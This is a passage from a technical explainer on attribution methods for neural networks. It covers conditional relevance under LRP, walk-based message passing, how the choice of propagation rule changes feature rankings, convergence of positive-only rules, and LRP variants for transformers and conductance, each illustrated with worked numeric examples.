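The two numbers add up to one, as conditional probabilities would, but 400% and −300% make no sense as proportions. C's effects through P and Q nearly cancel, so dividing each by their small total gives large ratios. A small change in C's effect on P or Q could bring that total closer to zero and make the ratios even larger.

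The probability of C and Q together can't exceed the probability of C alone, but here the joint relevance of C and Q is four times the relevance of C. Xiong and colleagues write that adding a unit from another layer decreases the joint relevance, as it would a probability, but this is guaranteed only when no walk has negative relevance.

Shares in the usual direction have a milder form of the same problem. B contributed 25% of P and C contributed −25%, but A's share is 4/4, or 100%, which could be misread as meaning that A was P's only source. A share measures a contribution relative to the net total, so it can exceed 100% when other features' contributions have the opposite sign.

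Multiplying $R(Q\mid C)=4$ by C's relevance of 1/18 still gives the correct joint relevance of 2/9, and so does multiplying C's share of Q by Q's relevance. However, we can no longer read each ratio as a part of a whole.

When the concept's relevance is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, and NRM sets the conditional relevance to zero by convention. This can hide real effects. In the earlier case where a channel's two positions had relevances of 4 and −4, F and G scored 2 and −2 through the channel, but their shares would both be zero. Reporting the joint scores next to the shares is safer, especially for concepts whose own relevance is small.

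The analogy is exact if the calculation leaves out negative contributions. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) ignores every connection with a negative weight and rescales the remaining contributions to sum to one. Since the activations are also non-negative, each share is a probability. A walker starts at the output, picks one unit in the layer below according to the shares, and repeats this until it reaches the bottom layer. A unit's score is the probability that the walker visits it.

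In the worked example, this gives A and B shares of 4/5 and 1/5 in P, and C gets nothing. All of C's relevance then passes through Q, so $R(Q\mid C)$ is 1 instead of 4. But C's total rises from 1/18 to 2/9, and the explanation no longer shows that C lowered P. For someone who wants to know what held a concept back, that loss outweighs the benefit of tidy proportions.

### Adding up walks without listing them

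The definitions would be of little use if a computer had to list every walk. One of the networks that Xiong and colleagues tested takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. About 25.7 million walks (784 × 256 × 128) lead to a single output, but they use only about 234,000 connections. Another hidden layer of 128 units would multiply the number of walks by 128, to 3.3 billion, but add only about 16,000 connections.

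Many walks share the same upper part, and this makes a shortcut possible. To find the joint relevance of D and Q in the worked example, we could add up two walks, one through B and one through C:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}=\tfrac{2}{9}.$$

Both products begin with Q's relevance of 1/3, so the method can compute it once. It stores one number for each unit, called a message, and reuses it for every walk that continues downward from that unit. This is the distributive law, $ab+ac=a(b+c)$, applied layer by layer.

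The theorem in NRM states this for any selection of units. Let $S^{(l)}$ be the selected units in layer $l$, or all the units in that layer if the researcher selected none. The messages start with the output's relevance and pass downward by

$$\mu^{(l-1)}_i=\sum_{j\in S^{(l)}}R(i\mid j)\,\mu^{(l)}_j.$$

Adding up the messages of the selected units at the lowest layer with a selection gives the joint relevance of the whole selection. The calculation can stop there because the shares below a unit add up to one, so following its relevance further down and summing it would return the same number.

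This is an LRP backward pass with masks, so any LRP method with normalised shares computes the relevance of the set of walks that its masks leave open. The result also holds for negative shares, because the distributive law holds for negative numbers.

The idea came from work on graph neural networks, which take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node collects information from its neighbours, so a walk through the layers is also a walk across the graph. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) introduced walk relevance in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* because a score for one node does not show whether it matters by itself or through its connections. Their method, GNN-LRP, masks all but one node at each layer and needs a separate backward pass for each walk. They noted that dropping the mask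 at one layer sums over all the nodes a walk could visit there. This is the same operation as marginalising in NRM.

In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) recognised that a walk's relevance has the same form as the probability of a path in a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. They adapted existing efficient ways of summing such probabilities to score subgraphs, such as a group of atoms. A subgraph's score adds up the relevance of the walks that never leave it. For a five-node subgraph and a seven-layer network, listing the walks took 142 seconds, while their message-passing method took just under 10 milliseconds. They also defined a looser score that includes walks that step outside the subgraph, discounted for each outside step.

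### Why the top-ranked feature can lead to the wrong route

A natural way to trace how a concept came about is to use conditional scores to find the feature that contributed most to it, then the feature that contributed most to that one, and so on. This is a greedy search, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. Achtibat and colleagues build their concept graphs this way, except that they keep the top two channels at each step. According to Xiong and colleagues, such a search often fails to find the interaction with the highest joint relevance.

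Suppose a concept gets 60% of its relevance from unit M and 40% from unit N. M gets its relevance equally from five features, while N gets 90% from one feature, W, that isn't connected to M.

| Route | Share at first step | Share at second step | Share of the concept's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through M to any one of its five features | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Through N to W | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

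The greedy search goes to M and ends on a route that accounts for 12% of the concept. The strongest route, through N, accounts for three times as much. Keeping the top two units at each step would find it here, but not if N had ranked third.

A feature that suppresses a suppressor supports the concept. For example, shares of −0.5 and −0.4 multiply to 0.2. A search that always follows the highest signed score also misses this path, because its first step has a negative share.

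Scoring the lower layer directly, with one backward pass from the concept, would rank W first with 0.36, but it would not separate the routes. A feature could score 0.4 through eight routes worth 0.05 each, and we could not tell from its score that each route contributed little.

Checking every combination of channels is practical for two layers. If each layer has 512 channels, there are 262,144 pairs, but 512 backward passes, one per channel in the upper layer, are enough to score them all. With more layers, there are soon too many combinations to check.

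*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for finding the strongest walks without trying them all. It resembles message passing, but each unit keeps the largest product that reaches it instead of the sum. In the invented case, M keeps 0.6, N keeps 0.4, M's features keep 0.12 each, and W keeps 0.36. Discarding the weaker walks into a unit doesn't make the search miss the strongest walk, because any continuation multiplies all the walks into that unit by the same factor.

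This reasoning fails with negative factors because the most negative product so far may become the largest positive one after the next step. The search therefore ranks walks by absolute relevance and goes down the ranking until it has enough positive ones. In tests with propagation rules that sufficiently favour positive contributions, more than half of the top walks were positive, so the search did not have to list many more walks than it needed.

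The search is exact for walks through single neurons but only approximate for walks through groups of neurons, such as all the neurons of a graph node. Many weak walks between two groups can have a larger total than a single strong walk elsewhere, so the best neuron-level walk may not lie on the best group-level walk. The same would apply to walks through channels.

Xiong and colleagues tested the approximate version on simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, where a graph network predicted who would be infected after four time steps. The true chain of infection was among the five strongest walks about 94% of the time. This is good but indirect evidence, because a network may predict an infection correctly without relying on the chain that caused it. Finding the strongest walk took 0.14 seconds, and they estimated that an exhaustive search would take more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000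 years. They say an immediate application is a finer-grained version of CRP's concept analysis, though their experiments cover only graph networks.

### Comparing scores from different layers

The total relevance in a layer does not affect rankings within that layer, but it does affect rankings that mix layers. If a propagation rule passes down 1.5 points of relevance for every point a unit receives, features further from the output look more relevant merely because their scores have been multiplied more times.

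To demonstrate this, Xiong and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a hidden state at each step. They generated sequences of 100 steps in which the input was always the same except at step 80, where it randomly took one of two other values. That value determined the correct class. The network had 16 hidden units and classified every sequence correctly, so step 80 should get by far the highest relevance.

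NRM treats each update of the hidden state as a layer, so late inputs enter close to the output and early ones enter up to 100 layers away. Xiong and colleagues used a propagation rule that weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. They set α to 1.5 and β to 0, which makes the total grow by half at every layer. Without normalisation, the scores grew so large towards the start of the sequence that they hid step 80, the input that matters. The first input lies 80 layers further back, which adds a factor of $1.5^{80}$, or about $10^{14}$. With the shares scaled to sum to one at every layer, step 80 stood out clearly.

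This toy experiment uses settings chosen to make the problem visible. The usual choice of β = α − 1 keeps the total constant, so ordinary LRP would not explode like this. The problem applies to rules, or parts of a network, where the total changes from layer to layer.

Layers with equal totals are not comparable in every respect, because the amount of cancellation between positive and negative relevances can differ. In the variant of the worked example where the output is 3P − Q, the normalised relevances of P and Q are 2 and −1, which add up to one. Two units with relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 would also add up to one, but a score of 2 does not make P more than three times as important as the unit with 0.6. Achtibat and colleagues divide by the sum of absolute values when they compare images. Doing so here would give P 2/3 and Q −1/3, but the scores would no longer add up to a fixed total.

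For a group of units spread over several layers, joint relevance counts only the walks that pass through selected units in every one of those layers. Xiong and colleagues define an alternative that divides each walk's relevance equally among its units, so that the scores of all the units in the network add up to one. In the worked example, each walk has three units (a feature, a concept and the output). C and Q together then get a third of 1/18 plus a third of 1/3, or about 0.13, compared with a joint relevance of 0.22. This version could divide a prediction among separate parts of a network. In a preliminary comparison on VGG-16, however, its heatmaps changed little when the researchers selected different groups of units, probably because it also counts walks that pass through only part of the group.

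## How does the propagation rule change the scores?

The worked example used the basic LRP rule, which splits each unit's relevance in proportion to its signed inputs. Researchers have since devised other rules, mostly because the basic one can give noisy or unstable scores in deep networks. Changing the rule doesn't affect the network or its output, but it can change how the features rank by relevance.

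### Five propagation rules

Each formula below gives the relevance that unit $j$ passes down to unit $i$. As before, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$, and $z_j$ is the total. A superscript plus keeps positive values and replaces the rest with zero, and a superscript minus does the same for negative values.

The basic rule, $R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$, becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contribute 10 and −9.9. The total is 0.1, so the inputs get scores of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

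$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}R_j.$$

With ε = 0.4, the two scores shrink to 20 and −19.8. They now add up to 0.2 because ε has absorbed the other 0.8. A tiny ε only prevents division by zero, but a larger one also shrinks the relevance passed through units whose inputs nearly cancel.

The gamma rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions:

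$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^{+})}R_j.$$

Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule, and as γ grows, negative contributions count for less and less.

The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed, divides up the positive and negative contributions separately, so that they can't cancel in a denominator:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}-\beta\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

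The condition on α and β preserves conservation as long as the unit has inputs of both signs. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 keeps only the positive contributions. This positive-only rule is usually called z-plus. *Playing the network backward* (2026) equates it with the rule in Excitation Backprop, whose shares behave like probabilities.

The table applies all five rules to the worked example, where P has a relevance of 12 and Q has 6.

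| Rule | A, B and C through P | A, B and C in total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12, 3, −3 | 13, 4, 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | 9.6, 2.4, −2.4 | 10.5, 3.3, 1.0 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 10.7, 2.7, −1.3 | 11.7, 3.7, 2.7 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 19.2, 4.8, −12 | 20.2, 5.8, −8 |
| Positive-only | 9.6, 2.4, 0 | 10.6, 3.4, 4 |

(Q has no negative inputs, so the alpha-beta formula, taken literally, would pass down 12 points instead of 6. The table splits Q's relevance in plain proportion instead.)

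The ranking depends on the propagation rule as well as on the network. Under the positive-only rule, C overtakes B in the totals because C's negative effect through P no longer offsets its 4 points through Q. The gamma rule produces the same reversal once γ exceeds 4.

Through P alone, though, every rule gives the order A, B, C. This is true in general for a single active unit without a bias and the layer directly below it. The rules rescale the positive contributions by one factor and the negative ones by another, which can create ties at zero but can't reverse the signed order. (A ranking by absolute value can change. B and C tie for P under the basic rule, but C is well ahead under alpha-beta.)

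The choice of rule matters more when the calculation adds up scores from several units, as it does for a whole channel or over several layers. In the extended example, feature D supplies all of B and three quarters of C, so it supports P through B and opposes it through C. Its conditional score for P is 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 under the basic rule, 2.4 under the positive-only rule, and 4.8 − 9 = −4.2 under the alpha-beta rule. We can't tell from a score whether D helped or hindered P unless we know which rule produced it.

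### The basic rule as gradient times activation

In a ReLU network, the basic rule has a simpler form. Write $g_j=\partial f/\partial a_j$ for the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to unit $j$, and suppose that the unit's relevance is $R_j=a_jg_j$. This is true at the output, where the relevance is $f$ and the gradient is one. An active ReLU unit has $a_j=z_j$, so its message to unit $i$ is

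$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_jg_j=a_iw_{ij}g_j.$$

Inactive units send nothing. Adding up the messages from all active units gives

$$R_i=a_i\sum_{j\ \text{active}}w_{ij}g_j=a_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i},$$

by the chain rule, and the same step works at every lower layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the equivalence holds for networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

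For a single concept unit $c$, the conditional score is then

$$R_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_c}.$$

C's score through P, for instance, is 4 × (−0.25) × 3 = −3. Leaving out the factor of 3 gives the score with P's own activation as the seed. Any software that computes gradients can therefore produce these conditional rankings without an LRP library.

Under this formula, a bias changes P's relevance but not the features' scores through P. If P had a bias of 2, its activation would be 6 and its relevance 18. A, B and C would still score 12, 3 and −3, because their activations and the gradients wouldn't change, and the remaining 6 would belong to the bias. With a bias of −2, P's relevance would be only 6, but the features' scores would still add up to 12. In both cases the features keep their ranking, but dividing their scores by P's relevance no longer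 gives shares that sum to one.

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) describe three ways to handle the bias. They prefer to treat it as an extra unit that keeps its relevance. The other two are to spread that relevance equally among the inputs or to leave the bias out of the calculation. Equal spreading gives some relevance even to features with zero activation, which is odd for a ranking of which features contributed.

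### Why one network gets several rules

In a deep network, small changes in the input can change the gradient erratically because many ReLUs switch on and off. The basic rule multiplies activations by this gradient, so its scores are also noisy.

The propagation rule has a large effect on scores for vision transformers. Achtibat and colleagues tested explanations by replacing parts of an image in order of relevance and, separately, in reverse order. They scored each method by the gap between the two curves, so a higher score means the ranking better separates important parts from unimportant ones. On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, an existing version of LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, while random rankings scored 0.01. The researchers saw no comparable noise in language models, where they use the epsilon rule throughout.

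Explanations of image networks usually use different rules for different layers. For VGG-16, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) used the basic rule in the dense layers near the output and the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with γ varying between 1.0 and 0.01 from layer to layer. Negative evidence is important in the dense layers because they separate the classes, while the long chain of convolutional layers needs more protection from noise.

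The pixels got a rule of their own. Under the other rules, a pixel with value zero always gets zero relevance, although a black pixel may be just what the network was looking for. The pixel rule avoids this by comparing each pixel's contribution with the lowest one possible:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^{+}-h_iw_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k\left(z_{kj}-l_kw_{kj}^{+}-h_kw_{kj}^{-}\right)}R_j,$$

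where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values that pixel $i$ can take. A ranking of hidden channels never uses this rule, because its backward pass stops before the pixels.

A conditional ranking may not benefit from careful treatment of the dense layers. If the concept is a convolutional channel and the backward pass starts from its own activation, only the rules in the layers below it affect the result. The short example for zennit-crp uses the EpsilonPlusFlat preset, which applies the epsilon rule to dense layers and the positive-only rule to convolutional ones. With this preset, every layer below a convolutional concept except the first uses the positive-only rule.

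### Do positive-only scores still depend on the concept?

Sixt and colleagues argue that the positive-only rule gradually erases information about where relevance came from. If they are right, the ranking of features in layers far below the concept's layer may be similar whichever concept the researcher chose.

Their argument treats the shares between two layers as a matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $Z$ is the share of upper unit $j$ that goes to lower unit $i$. If $r^{(k)}$ is the list of relevances in layer $k$, then

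$$r^{(0)}=Z^{(1)}Z^{(2)}\cdots Z^{(k)}\,r^{(k)}.$$

Each column of the product shows how one unit's relevance spreads over the bottom layer. Under the positive-only rule no share is negative, and each column sums to one. Adding a layer therefore replaces the columns with weighted averages of the old ones, and repeated averaging makes them more and more alike. In the limit all columns equal one vector $\mathbf{c}$, which makes the product a matrix of rank one. Whatever relevance the backward pass starts with, the result is

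$$r^{(0)}=\mathbf{c}\sum_j r^{(k)}_j.$$

The starting vector now sets only the size of the scores. Conditioning on one unit means starting with a single nonzero entry, so every concept in that layer would produce the same ranking in the layers below.

A made-up network shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has a left and a right unit. The left unit passes 80% of its relevance to the left unit below it, and the right unit passes 40% of its relevance to that same unit. The rest goes to the right unit below. The table gives the share that reaches the left unit in the bottom layer, both for this network and for a variant with negative shares, in which 120% and −40% replace 80% and 40%.

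| Layers below the concept | Positive-only, left concept | Positive-only, right concept | With negative shares, left concept | With negative shares, right concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 120% | −40% |
| 2 | 72% | 56% | 152% | −104% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 65.0% | 285% | −370% |
| 8 | 66.7% | 66.6% | 1,498% | −2,797% |

One layer down, the right concept depends mostly on the right feature. Two layers down, both concepts rank the left feature first, and after eight layers their scores are almost identical. Allowing negative shares keeps the two concepts' scores distinct, but the scores grow until they are hard to interpret. Choosing a propagation rule for a deep network involves roughly this trade-off.

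Sixt and colleagues prove convergence for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the researchers also measured how close such networks come to converging. For each network, they used 200 test images, started the backward pass with pairs of random relevance vectors, and computed the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. A cosine similarity of one means that two vectors point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the methods tested reached at least 0.99, including the alpha-beta rule with the common setting α = 2, β = 1. Even in a six-layer network, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999.

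The exceptions were the basic rule and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each activation with its value on a reference input. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because positive and negative relevance can affect each other as they move back through the network's layers.

The same effect makes the maps for different classes hard to tell apart in ordinary explanations of an output. For one image, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

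Convolutional networks preserve some spatial information that dense layers would lose, because a unit can pass relevance only to the small patch below it. A concept at a bird's head and another at its feet can therefore still give different heatmaps. But Sixt and colleagues compared the relevance vectors separately at each position, so the convergence they found was in the mix of channels. This is more worrying for channel rankings, because two concepts that respond to the same part of an image could get nearly the same list of lower-level features, even if they use those features differently.

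This objection doesn't apply to a ranking one layer below the concept, because there is only one matrix between neighbouring layers and nothing has converged yet. A ranking ten layers below is much more vulnerable to it.

### Mixed rules and randomisation tests

One reply is that practitioners rarely use the positive-only rule everywhere. Sixt and colleagues tested a common mixture, with the basic rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the mixture helped somewhat. Changes near the output altered the relative intensity of different regions of the map, but not the detail within each region, and convergence began as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the mixture didn't solve the problem. It also can't help a conditional ranking that starts inside the convolutional layers.

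The gamma rule is more promising for keeping the scores distinct, because some shares can be negative as long as γ is finite, so the theorem doesn't apply. Distinct scores still aren't guaranteed, since the gamma rule is close to the positive-only rule when γ is large.

In 2018, Gu and colleagues proposed another remedy for LRP, which is to subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Subtraction makes small differences visible, but according to Sixt and colleagues it doesn't remove the underlying convergence. If two rankings have become nearly identical, their difference may be mostly noise.

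Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, dispute a different part of the evidence. Critics often test explanations by randomising a network's weights, starting with the layers nearest the output. If the heatmap barely changes, they conclude that it doesn't reflect what the network learned. LRP variants do poorly on this test. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of images with blurred copies, LRP variants identified the regions that mattered to the prediction much better than gradient-based methods did.

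Binder and colleagues give two explanations for the mismatch. First, the randomisation test measures how similar two heatmaps are, and two heatmaps of random dots are very dissimilar, so a useless, noisy explanation can get an excellent score. Second, a network with randomised upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Their theorem implies that when two equally large groups of units differ in activation by a factor of at least ten, and the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights.

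Skip connections preserve still more of the signal. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the output scores before and after were strongly correlated, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. An explanation that changed completely would therefore have been wrong. They conclude that randomisation can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank explanation methods.

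This is a good answer to the randomisation test, but it doesn't refute the rank-one theorem. The cosine test keeps the weights fixed and changes only the relevance that enters the backward pass, which is much closer to a researcher picking a different concept. Some overlap between concepts is real, since they may share strong lower-level features, but the positive-only rule itself adds more.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a later explanation by showing that rules which filter out negative terms align the backward signal with the input. It proves that for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough units, the result is approximately the input image, even though such a network has learned nothing. The paper interprets these maps as showing the input information that the network used,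 rather than as scores for each input. This interpretation is harder to reconcile with ranking features, which requires scores that reflect how much each feature counted.

A researcher can check for convergence by ranking the lower features for several other concepts in the same layer, on the same input. If the rankings are nearly identical under the positive-only rule but differ under the basic rule, the similarity probably comes from the propagation rule.

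### What transformers need

A transformer processes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If $x_i$ is the information available at position $i$, the output of an attention layer at position $j$ is a weighted sum,

$$y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}x_i,$$

in which the attention weight $p_{ij}$ sets how much position $j$ takes from position $i$. Unlike ordinary weights, attention weights depend on the input. The network computes them by comparing the tokens with each other and applying a softmax function, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one.

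Gradient times activation overcounts when both factors of a product depend on the input. If a unit multiplies 2 by 3, each factor gets a score of 6, so the total is 12, twice the output. The method undercounts in normalisation layers. These layers divide a token's activations by a measure of their overall size, so doubling all the activations barely changes the result, and the input scores add up to almost zero.

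Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, solved both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. Each layer then becomes linear, and the basic rule for attention is

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_ip_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}p_{i'j}}R(y_j).$$

In practice, a programmer treats those two quantities as constants when computing gradients, then multiplies gradient by activation as usual. The conditional formula for ReLU networks still applies, but uses the modified gradient instead of the ordinary one.

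Two more changes cover the feed-forward blocks, where many of a language model's features are found. Most transformers use smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, and a unit's relevance passes through them unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and left this step out. Many recent models also contain multiplicative gates, where one part of the network scales the output of another. Each factor gets half the relevance of the product, so if 2 and 3 are multiplied to give 6, each gets 3 points. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines all four rules to rank the components of language models.

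AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the constant normalisation factor but does not hold attention constant. It gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the information they carry. The first half then continues through the softmax, by

$$R_i=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_k R'_k\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ is the corresponding output, and $R'_i$ is that output's relevance. From there it reaches the features that determined where the model attended.

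Suppose a concept becomes active because an attention layer copied a name from earlier in the sentence. If the attention weights are held constant, the features that represent the name get credit, but the features that made the model attend to that position get none through this layer. Under AttnLRP, both can get credit. Holding the weights constant can therefore show what information the concept received, but not why the model attended to that position.

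Tests have given conflicting results about which version is more accurate. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of relevance and found that AttnLRP beat constant attention on LLaMA 2 7B, by 10.93 to 7.85 for next-word prediction on Wikipedia text. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed one token at a time from the input of BERT, an older language model, and compared the effects with the relevance scores. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for constant attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Holding attention constant helped most in the middle and later layers. Both studies scored input tokens, so they give only indirect guidance on ranking hidden features.

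You et al. also show that splitting a product's score equally between its two inputs makes the scores depend on how a programmer groups the multiplication. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by first multiplying 2 by 3, the three factors get 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any factor to zero would make the product zero, so the difference has no basis in what the network computes. AttnLRP scores from two simplified attention networks that computed the same function in a different order had a correlation of only 0.79.

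Recent work still combines these ideas in different ways. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, holds attention constant and uses the gamma rule for linear and convolutional layers, with a separate γ for each type. Before it starts, it checks that every normalisation layer follows the modified rule and stops if one doesn't, because a single missed layer could remove most of the relevance without causing an error message.

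### Methods without propagation rules

Neuron conductance avoids the choice of rule by averaging gradients over many inputs. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that starts from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, and changes it step by step into the actual input. At each step it multiplies the gradient by the change in the input, and then it adds up the results. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, restrict this calculation to what flows through one hidden unit $y$:

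$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\right]_{x(\alpha)}d\alpha,\qquad x(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,x'+\alpha\,x,$$

where $x'$ is the baseline, $x$ is the actual input, and $F$ is the output. Both derivatives are taken at the point $x(\alpha)$, which moves from the baseline to the actual input as α runs from zero to one. This is the counterpart of CRP's score for an input feature, a hidden unit and the output. Summing over all inputs $i$ gives the total conductance of the unit.

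The sum over inputs made the original calculation slow. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their implementation scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that the sum isn't needed. By the chain rule, the total conductance depends only on how the hidden unit's own activation changes along the path.

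The same formula can score a lower feature $i$ for a concept $c$, with the concept's activation in place of the output. With $n$ steps along the path, and $x^{(k)}$ as the input at step $k$, the score is approximately

$$S_i=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}\left(a_i(x^{(k)})-a_i(x^{(k-1)})\right).$$

Multiplying each term by $\partial f/\partial a_c$ at the same step counts only the part that affects the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that the approach extends to groups of neurons and to sequences of neurons in several layers.

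With enough steps, the scores of all features in a layer add up to the difference between the concept's activation on the actual input and on the baseline. This property, called completeness, resembles conservation but needs no special treatment of biases.

If every lower feature is zero at the baseline and the gradient is constant along the path, conductance equals gradient times activation, so it gives the same result as the basic LRP rule. P in the worked example meets these conditions if A, B and C grow from zero in proportion. Both methods then give 4, 1 and −1 with P's activation as the seed.

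Conductance and the basic rule give different scores when P has a bias of −2. P then stays at zero for the first half of the path and rises to 2 in the second half. Conductance counts only the second half and gives 2, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to P's activation. The basic rule still gives 4, 1 and −1, and assigns the remaining −2 to the bias. Both methods rank the features in the same order here, but the rankings can differ if some features grow mostly while P is inactive and others mostly after it becomes active.

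Saturation makes the scores differ more. Suppose a concept's activation equals a feature's activation up to a cap of 1, and the feature is at 2. A small change in the feature doesn't change the concept's activation, so the gradient and the basic rule's score are both zero. Conductance includes the part of the path below the cap and gives the feature a score of 1. The conductance score is better for explaining why the concept is active.

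Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so a calculation with 50 steps takes about 50 times as much work as a single LRP pass. The result also depends on the baseline. At the intermediate steps, the network processes half-faded images or blended word representations that may not have occurred in training.

The extra computation doesn't always change the results much. Shrikumar and colleagues reset groups of hidden neurons in a digit classifier to their baseline activations and compared the effect on the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance with 10 steps and 255.3 for the gradient multiplied by each neuron's difference from its baseline activation. Conductance took 564 seconds and the simpler method took 14, although better batching would have narrowed the gap. They warn against expecting similar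 agreement elsewhere, because saturation can make the simpler method's scores misleading.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar co-developed, did better than both in that layer, with an error of 145.7 and a run time of 15 seconds. It handles saturation by using the differences between the input and a reference input, without following the path between them. But like LRP, it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

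## What can serve as the concept, and how do we know what it means?

CRP's mask selects a channel by its number, and a person then has to work out what that channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that each channel encodes exactly one concept. This assumption fails when a unit responds to several unrelated things, or when it takes several units to encode one concept.

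### When units and concepts don't match

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) shows that one neuron in an image classifier responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so unrelated features have to share neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two terms as synonyms. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and it can have causes other than superposition.

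Polysemanticity does little harm to the conditional scores for a single image. On a photograph of a dog, features for fur activate the neuron that responds to both dogs and mazes, so those features receive the relevance. But a researcher who had labelled the neuron "maze" would wrongly conclude that the network treats fur as evidence of a maze.

Averaging over images is riskier. Suppose that a fur feature contributes 8 on each dog picture and nothing on mazes, while a feature for parallel lines does the reverse. Over equal numbers of dog and maze pictures, each feature averages 4, as if the neuron responded to fur and lines together, even though no image has that combination. The same problem can arise within one image if a convolutional channel responds to a dog in one place and a maze in another and the researcher adds up the scores over all positions.

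If several units encode a concept, a mask that keeps only one of them leaves out everything that passes through the others. Suppose that P and Q in the worked example together encode a concept, which we measure by adding their activations. With P's activation as the seed, A, B and C score 4, 1 and −1, so C seems to work against the concept. Adding the scores through Q gives 5, 2 and 3, so C now ranks second.

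Achtibat and colleagues look for channels that may belong together by comparing their activation maps. Let $\mathbf{z}^q_m$ be the activations of channel $q$ on image $m$. They average the cosine similarity of two channels over the $k$ example images that represent channel $q$, repeat this with the images for channel $p$, and take the mean:

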